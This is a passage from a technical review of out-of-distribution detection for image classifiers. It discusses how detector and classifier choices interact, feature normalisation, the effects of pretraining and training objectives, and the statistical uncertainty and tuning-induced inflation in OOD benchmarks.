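Replacing ResNet-50 with EVA02-L lowers the FPR@95 of MSP by 15 points, while replacing MSP with the best detector on ResNet-50 lowers it by less than six. MSP, the oldest detector, therefore performs better on EVA02-L, the strongest classifier, than any detector does on ResNet-50, the weakest. A paper that introduces a new score together with a new network can easily credit the score with an improvement that came from the network.

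The effect of a detection method depends on the classifier. ReAct makes the energy score eight points worse on ResNet-50 and slightly better on EVA02-L. With Mahalanobis, DINOv3-7B looks worse than ResNet-50, but with relative Mahalanobis++ it is the best of the four classifiers. A ranking of classifiers based on a single detector may therefore mostly reflect how well each classifier suits that detector.

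The effect of a training recipe also depends on the detector. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, AugMix raised near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K by 1.5 points for MSP and by 4.0 points for ASH, which reached 82.2%, the best result in that comparison. RegMixup, which trains on blends of two images, improved MSP's score slightly on ImageNet-200 but lowered ASH's by three points.

### Why normalising features helps

*Mahalanobis++* (2025) traces part of the mismatch between classifiers and the Mahalanobis score to the length of the feature vector. Some outliers produce unusually short vectors. As the features h shrink towards zero, the squared distance to a class mean μ approaches

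μᵀ C⁻¹ μ

which no longer depends on what the image shows. If that value is within the normal range for ID images, the detector accepts the outlier.

The remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the distances:

ĥ = h / ‖h‖

After this step, outliers with short feature vectors can get low scores, and the features fit the bell-shaped model better. The paper reports consistent improvements across architectures, training methods and outlier sets.

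The later results on Fi-ImageNet-1k mostly agree. Normalisation lowered FPR@95 by 7 to 18 points for five of the eight main classifiers and by 1.7 points for EVA02-L, but made almost no difference for ViT-B and DINOv2. The ordinary Mahalanobis score had done best on NINCO with a ViT-B, so feature length may never have been much of a problem for that type of classifier. Short feature vectors might also explain some of the failures on black and white images, since the cosine score, which ignores length, failed those tests less often.

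### Pretraining and accuracy

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared 26 classifiers on NINCO in 2023. With MSP, the mean FPR fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose. This relationship disappeared when they used the best detector for each classifier. The classifiers trained only on ImageNet-1K then all had about the same mean FPR, and most of those pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a lower one. BiT-m, a pretrained convolutional network with an accuracy of only 82%, did better than every classifier trained only on ImageNet-1K.

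More training data did not always improve detection. Classifiers that started from CLIP were among the most accurate but were surprisingly bad at detecting outliers, and CLIP without further training did worse than ordinary ImageNet-1K classifiers.

The 2026 results include seven pairs of similar networks, one pretrained on ImageNet-21K and one not, which control for architecture. Pretraining lowered the best FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k in all seven pairs, by 4.7 points on average. The reduction ranged from 1.3 points for one DeiT3 network to 10.7 for a ViT-B.

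Higher accuracy cannot fully explain the drop in FPR@95. Pretraining raised accuracy by 1.5 points in both ConvNeXt-B and another DeiT3 network, but it lowered FPR@95 by 6.8 points in the first and 1.5 in the second. In two CLIP-based classifiers, an extra stage of training on about 12,000 ImageNet classes lowered FPR@95 by more than three points and hardly changed accuracy.

Bitterwolf and colleagues used NINCO to test whether pretraining helps because the network has already been trained on the outlier classes. They found that pretraining did not especially help with outlier classes that ImageNet-21K contains. Learning finer distinctions in general may therefore matter more than training on a particular outlier class, at least for the network they examined.

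### Changing the training objective

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is −log p for the probability p of the correct class. Genç and colleagues compared it with three alternatives:

- **Triplet loss** takes an image, another of the same class and one of a different class, and penalises the network unless the first two are closer together by a set margin.
- **Prototype loss** learns a centre for each class and computes class probabilities from the distances to these centres.
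- **Average precision loss** trains the network to rank the images of each class above all others.

The comparison uses a ResNet-18 trained five times for each objective and dataset, on the *OpenOOD v1.5* splits. The training settings were chosen by accuracy on the ID validation images. The table gives accuracy, then near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC, all in per cent.

| Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
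|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.0 / 88.2 / 91.0 | 77.1 / 80.9 / 80.5 | 86.7 / 83.5 / 91.2 |
| Average precision | 94.9 / 88.8 / 92.3 | 77.2 / 79.3 / 77.7 | 86.7 / 82.5 / 90.5 |
| Prototype | 95.1 / 87.9 / 91.3 | 78.2 / 80.0 / 79.9 | 86.1 / 80.8 / 89.7 |
| Triplet | 93.6 / 88.9 / 92.3 | 69.0 / 77.0 / 80.5 | 68.1 / 74.4 / 84.7 |

Cross-entropy was the most consistent loss. Triplet loss detected outliers slightly better on CIFAR-10 but much worse on ImageNet-200, perhaps because useful triplets are harder to find among 200 classes. Triplet loss also led by 0.04 points on CIFAR-100's far group, but this difference is negligible because results varied by about a point between runs.

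Genç and colleagues tested whether neighbouring objectives in each ranking differed significantly. They ran 27 tests at the 5% level, so one or two would come out significant by chance even if the objectives were all equally good. Chance does not explain cross-entropy's one-point lead over average precision on ImageNet-200's near group, because the lead is about five times the standard deviation between runs.

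A larger limitation, which they acknowledge, is that each objective came with its own detector score. The triplet networks used the distance to the nearest training image, and the others used MSP or the entropy of the class probabilities, so the table compares combinations of objective and score.

*OpenOOD v1.5* helps to separate the effect of the score from that of the training, because it applied a nearest-neighbour score to ResNet-18 networks trained with cross-entropy. These networks reached 90.6% and 93.0% on CIFAR-10's near and far groups, compared with 88.9% and 92.3% for the triplet networks. On ImageNet-200, they led by more than seven points in both groups. The advantage of triplet loss on CIFAR-10 therefore probably came from its score rather than its training. The two teams' training settings and nearest-neighbour scores differed slightly, so a firm answer would require testing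 every objective with every score that can be applied to it.

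## What results on a few datasets can show

A detector in use will meet outliers from sources that nobody tested, yet researchers keep testing on the same few datasets. In *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) propose a detector that multiplies an existing score, such as the energy score, by a factor computed from the network's last feature map. For ImageNet classifiers, they take outliers from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, which were also used in a 2021 benchmark. For CIFAR classifiers, they use the six sets that Liu and colleagues used in 2020. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a CLIP-based method on the same four ImageNet sets.

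These lists contain fewer kinds of outlier than datasets. SUN and Places both show scenes, so the four sets used with ImageNet cover only plants, scenes and visual patterns. Four of the six sets used with CIFAR show scenes, and two of those four come from LSUN.

Hassan and colleagues give two reasons for not using the OpenOOD benchmarks. The first, which is fair, is that OpenOOD tunes detectors on example outliers, whereas they tune on ID images with added noise. The second is that OpenOOD leaves out difficult material, including SUN, Places and four categories of Textures (bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled). But Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that these four match the ImageNet-1K classes for bubbles, honeycombs, spider webs and spirals. Much of the difficulty of these categories therefore comes from images that a detector should accept.

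The size of Catalyst's improvement also depends on the outliers. On the four ImageNet sets, its best version had an average FPR@95 of 17.0% with a ResNet-50, compared with 21.9% for SCALE, the best earlier detector in the test. On the harder pair of CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as outliers, it was only marginally better than SCALE.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A measured FPR can differ from the rate a user will experience because the test has too few images or because it has too few sources. The first error is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of all images from one source that a detector would accept at a fixed threshold. For a random image i from that source, let Zᵢ be 1 if the detector accepts it and 0 otherwise. Zᵢ has mean p and variance

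p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The measured FPR is the average of n such values. If the images are independent, its variance is p(1 − p)/n, so

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Fi-ImageNet-1k has 655 images, and EVA02-L's best detector accepts 65.0% of them. The standard error of that rate is √(0.65 × 0.35/655), or 1.86 percentage points. With 655 images, the standard error cannot exceed 1.95 points, because p(1 − p) is largest when the acceptance rate p is one half.

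Rozumnyi and colleagues compared this error with the differences between sources. When they drew random samples of 655 images from 14 other outlier sets, the standard deviation of FPR@95 between samples averaged 1.39 to 1.80 points, depending on the classifier. The standard deviation across the 14 sets was 12.7 to 16.4 points, 7 to 11 times as large.

More images from the same source cannot reduce this second uncertainty. They bring the measured rate closer to that source's p, but another source has a different p. Suppose a benchmark averages over k sources with n images each, and the sources' true rates have a standard deviation of τ. If the sources were a random sample of those a user might encounter, the standard error of the average would be

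√(τ²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn))

If the rate averages 21% and varies between sources with a standard deviation (τ) of 13 points, the standard error of the average over four sources is 6.55 points with 655 images per source and 6.50 points with 10,000. With 14 sources of 655 images each, it drops to 3.5 points, though the rate on any single new source could still be far from the average.

Benchmark builders don't choose sources at random, so even this calculation may be too optimistic. EVA02-L's best FPR@95 averages 21.2% over the 14 earlier sets, with a standard deviation of 13 points. On the new source, Fi-ImageNet-1k, it is 65.0%, more than three standard deviations above that average, so a prediction based on the earlier sets would have been far too low.

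Part of the spread comes from images of known classes in the outlier sets. Across the 11 sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned, the standard deviation of EVA02-L's results falls from 14.5 points to 9.9 after cleaning. The remaining spread is still several times the sampling error for 655 images.

Comparisons between models often generalize to new datasets better than the rates themselves, because a difficult set tends to raise every model's FPR. EVA02-L had a lower best FPR@95 than ResNet-50 on all 15 sets, by 12.5 to 51.2 points, so a new source would probably not reverse that order. But EVA02-L's average lead over another strong classifier, ConvNeXtV2-L, was only 2.3 points on the 14 earlier sets, and ConvNeXtV2-L did better on four of them.

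### Tuning on one source and testing on another

The problem gets worse when researchers use example outliers to build a detector. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets:

1. Train a classifier on the first dataset, which supplies the ID images.
2. Choose the detector's threshold and other settings using outliers from the second dataset.
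3. Measure how accurately the detector separates new ID images from outliers in the third dataset.
4. Repeat with other combinations and average the results.

The tests used equal numbers of in-distribution images and outliers, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The datasets ranged from handwritten digits to small photographs, with random noise also used as outliers. The usual two-dataset test allowed 46 combinations, and the three-dataset test allowed 308.

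A neural network trained directly to separate ID images from outliers failed most clearly. It was almost perfect on new images from the two datasets it had trained on, but its average accuracy was 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset. Detectors that could fit the example outliers more closely generally lost more accuracy. ODIN did best on the larger images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

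Some of the lost accuracy may come from the threshold. A detector can rank outliers from the third dataset correctly and still accept too many of them if its threshold was chosen to suit the second dataset. In the usual FPR@95 test, the threshold depends only on ID images, so this problem does not arise.

### How much of a reported gain survives

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the same effect on modern classifiers. They split the ID test images into halves A and B, and each outlier set t into two halves. They then computed two AUROC values for each outlier set:

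- **w(t)** comes from a score fitted to A and the first half of t.
- **h(t)** comes from a score fitted to A and the first halves of all the other outlier sets.

Both scores are tested on B and the second half of t, so they differ only in the source of the outliers used for fitting. The inflation is the average difference over all outlier sets in the benchmark T:

I = (1/|T|) × Σ [w(t) − h(t)]

The usual check on a fitted detector uses new images from the same source, as w(t) does. This can reveal that the detector has memorised individual images, but not that it has learned to recognise the source.

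The ImageNet experiments used 11 public classifiers and five outlier sets: SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. For CIFAR-100, Lee and Kang trained six architectures three times each and used six outlier sets. The table gives the average AUROC when the fit included outliers from the tested source and when it did not.

| What the score uses | ImageNet, source seen | ImageNet, source unseen | CIFAR-100, source seen | CIFAR-100, source unseen |
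|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting to outliers | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| 13 summary numbers, linear fit | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| 13 summary numbers, neural network | 93.37% | 89.84% | 87.62% | 79.77% |
| All features, linear fit | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |
| All features, neural network | 99.08% | 91.41% | 94.21% | 74.54% |

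The first row is a reference score that compares an image's distance to the nearest class mean with how much its distances to the class means vary. The 13 summary numbers include this nearest distance and the gap between the two largest logits.

On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features appeared to beat the reference score by 9.8 points, but the gain fell to 2.5 points when the outliers came from an unseen source. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points became a loss of 6.1, so someone using that detector on a new source would have done better without example outliers.

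The difference is even larger in FPR@95, which rose for the same linear fit from 5.0% to 35.3% on ImageNet and from 26.2% to 79.8% on CIFAR-100.

Ordinary overfitting, where a model has too many parameters for its data, does not explain these results. Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary numbers as input and increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000. AUROC rose from 92.1% to 93.4% on the seen source and fell from 90.2% to 89.8% on an unseen source, so the inflation, or gap between the two, grew from 1.9 to 3.6 points. Replacing the summary numbers with 13 random combinations of features, without adding parameters, raised it from 1.9 to 10.9 points.

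Adding sources to the fit helped. For one type of linear fit on ImageNet, AUROC on an unseen source rose from 84.8% with one other outlier set to 90.1% with four. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 67.0% with one set to 76.1% with five. It was still rising when the available sets ran out.

### Why access to class identity drives the effect

Lee and Kang attribute most of the inflation to the fit using information about which known class an image resembles. Suppose a classifier is trained on cats, dogs and trucks. Foxes from one outlier source have distances of 5, 3 and 9 to the three class means, and tractors from another source have distances of 9, 5 and 3. Both become 3, 5 and 9 when sorted, so a rule learned from the foxes' sorted distances also works for the tractors. With unsorted distances, the fit can learn from the foxes that outliers lie closest to dogs, which is false of the tractors.

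They tested this by fitting linear scores to each image's distances from all the class means, either sorted or unsorted. Both versions contain the same numbers, and both fits have the same number of parameters. The inflation was 3.1 points with sorted distances and 8.3 points with unsorted ones on ImageNet, and 6.8 and 16.8 points on CIFAR-100. It was larger with unsorted distances for all 17 classifiers.

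For a linear score, a formula predicts the size of the inflation. Let Δₜ be the displacement from the average ID image to the average outlier in set t, measured in feature space relative to the spread of the features. A score fitted to set t can point along Δₜ, which separates the two groups by the full length ‖Δₜ‖. A score fitted to the other sets points along their average displacement, at an angle θₜ to Δₜ, and achieves a separation of only ‖Δₜ‖ cos θₜ. The loss is therefore

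‖Δₜ‖ × (1 − cos θₜ)

Suppose the displacement has length 3 and both groups form bell curves of equal width. The score fitted to set t then has an AUROC of 98.3%. A score fitted to the other sets still reaches 97.2% when cos θₜ is 0.9, but only 80.2% when it is 0.4. In the ImageNet experiments, the average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that hide class identity and 0.42 for inputs that expose it. Across 274 combinations of input and classifier, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured inflation.

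The formula can be evaluated without testing the fitted score on unseen sources, but calculating the angle requires outliers from several sources. Someone with only one outlier set therefore cannot use the formula as a warning.

Some images in the outlier sets contain known classes, which gives another reason to think that the linear fit on all features separated images by source. If these images scored like ordinary ID images, a perfect detector of new classes would average about 92.5% AUROC on the five ImageNet sets, given the contamination rates from the 2023 audit. The linear fit reached 98.9%. Images with hidden known classes often score lower than ordinary ID images, so a detector of new classes could exceed 92.5%, but the gap is large. Contamination cannot fully explain the inflation, because the fit also lost 7.6 points on NINCO, which contains no known classes.

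The separability probe of Long and colleagues had a high AUROC on SSB-hard, which suggested that better detectors could improve a lot there. But when Lee and Kang fitted a similar linear model, its AUROC on SSB-hard was 15.1 points lower if it had not seen outliers from that set. Much of the suggested improvement may therefore be possible only for detectors that have seen examples of the same outliers.

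### The exception: one constant

OpenOOD reserves one outlier dataset for tuning, and researchers commonly use it to choose a single constant. Lee and Kang found that this practice did not inflate results, and they conclude that tuning one number this way is sound. The difference between the two protocols they compared was −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 points on CIFAR-100.

The evidence for this result is narrower than for the others. The tuning data come from OpenImage-O for ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet for CIFAR-100, which are also test sets. On the other four ImageNet sets and five CIFAR-100 sets, the detector had not seen the tested source under either protocol, so there was little opportunity for inflation. Tuning the same constant on each tested source inflated AUROC by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 points on CIFAR-100. The constant also had little effect, since the tuned score was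 within 0.3 points of the reference score on both benchmarks.

Detectors such as MSP and the energy score use no example outliers, so their results cannot be inflated in this way. However, researchers still use results on the same few outlier sets to decide which new methods to develop and publish. This could favour methods that suit those sets, but neither protocol measures this effect.

### When the network has already seen the outlier classes

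A network can be pretrained on images of an outlier class even if that class is not one of the classifier's labels. A good result may then show that a detector can recover a distinction the network has already learned, rather than that it can detect something new to the network.

Bitterwolf and colleagues split NINCO into 55 classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and 9 that do not. They found that pretraining had no particular benefit for outlier classes in ImageNet-21K. Their figures include seven pairs of similar networks, with only one of each pair pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The table shows how much lower the mean FPR was for the pretrained networks, averaged over the seven pairs.

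| Detector | 9 classes without ImageNet-21K overlap | 55 classes with ImageNet-21K overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 7.1 points | 13.9 points |
| Mahalanobis | 21.2 points | 13.5 points |

In all seven pairs, pretraining helped MSP more on the classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K. It helped Mahalanobis more on the other classes in six of the seven. Exposure to the outlier classes therefore cannot be the main reason pretraining helps the Mahalanobis score, but it may contribute to the gain for MSP.

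The comparison is too small to settle the question. The group without overlap has only nine classes, so rejecting every image of one class instead of accepting them all moves that group's mean by 11 points. Bitterwolf and colleagues also caution that the two groups differ in difficulty.

Nobody can make even this rough division for most vision-language models. According to *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026), models such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions of image–text pairs, which have no fixed class list. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* sorts methods by whether they use example outlier images and whether they are given the outliers' names. But a method that receives neither may still rely on a network trained on many pictures of the outlier classes.

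For these models, "out-of-distribution" mostly means "not on the user's list of names". That definition is reasonable for someone who wants to reject photographs of common objects, such as mushrooms, whether or not the network has seen them before. But a good result on common objects is weak evidence of how a model will handle a newly discovered species or a rare defect in a machine part, which may never have appeared in the training data.

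For vision-language models, the best list of possible outlier names also varies with the outliers. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the names of lookalikes that Rozumnyi and colleagues got from a language model worked much better than WordNet words. Averaged over iNaturalist, Places and Textures, the WordNet words did better, with an FPR@95 of 38.4% compared with 62.1% for the lookalikes. A team that chose its list on those three datasets, which are three of the four usually used with ImageNet, would have chosen the wrong one for close relatives of the known classes.

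Lists written by a language model also add randomness. When Rozumnyi and colleagues generated one kind of list 30 times with the same prompt, FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k had a standard deviation of 7.8 points across the lists, about four times the sampling error from having 655 images.

### Wildlife cameras and medical images

The standard outlier sets show plants, scenes and visual patterns, largely in photographs that people took deliberately and put on the web. They are poor substitutes for the outliers a classifier would meet in wildlife monitoring or in a hospital. An automatic wildlife camera takes thousands of pictures of the same clearing, including many at night or with only part of an animal in view. In a hospital, an important outlier might be an X-ray that shows a disease outside the classifier's classes but otherwise looks like the training images.

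There is some direct evidence that results do not carry over to other data. Noda and colleagues, who built ImageNet-X, report that CLIP-based detectors performed significantly worse under covariate shift and on datasets meant to resemble real use. In earlier experiments by Shafaei and colleagues, detectors that worked well on handwritten digits were much less accurate on photographs.

Medical images need their own tests because both the known classes and the likely outliers are different. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that a CLIP-style model can only assign images to the categories it is given, so it may make "blind predictions" for anything else. A model given a list of five lung diseases will label a sixth as one of the five unless a detector flags the image. A low FPR on iNaturalist does not show that the detector would flag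 it, because a detector can tell plants from X-rays without recognizing any signs of lung disease.

Collecting many images from the application itself is not enough if they come from only a few cameras or hospitals. Pictures from one camera share a background and lighting, so the detector's errors on them are correlated. If there are n images in total, m per camera, and the errors on two images from the same camera have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent images is

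n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a team collects 500 outlier images from each of 20 cameras, the detector accepts 20% of the images, and its decisions on images from the same camera have a correlation of 0.1. The 10,000 images then estimate the acceptance rate only as precisely as about 196 independent images would, so the standard error is 2.9 percentage points instead of 0.4. Doubling the number of images per camera raises the effective sample size to just 198, while doubling the number of cameras raises it to 393.

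The team can also apply the hold-out protocol to its own data by tuning the detector on some cameras and testing it on the others. This would show how well the detector works on a new camera of the same kind. If the same outlier species appear on all the cameras, the test would not show how well the detector works on new species, so the team should hold out some species as well.
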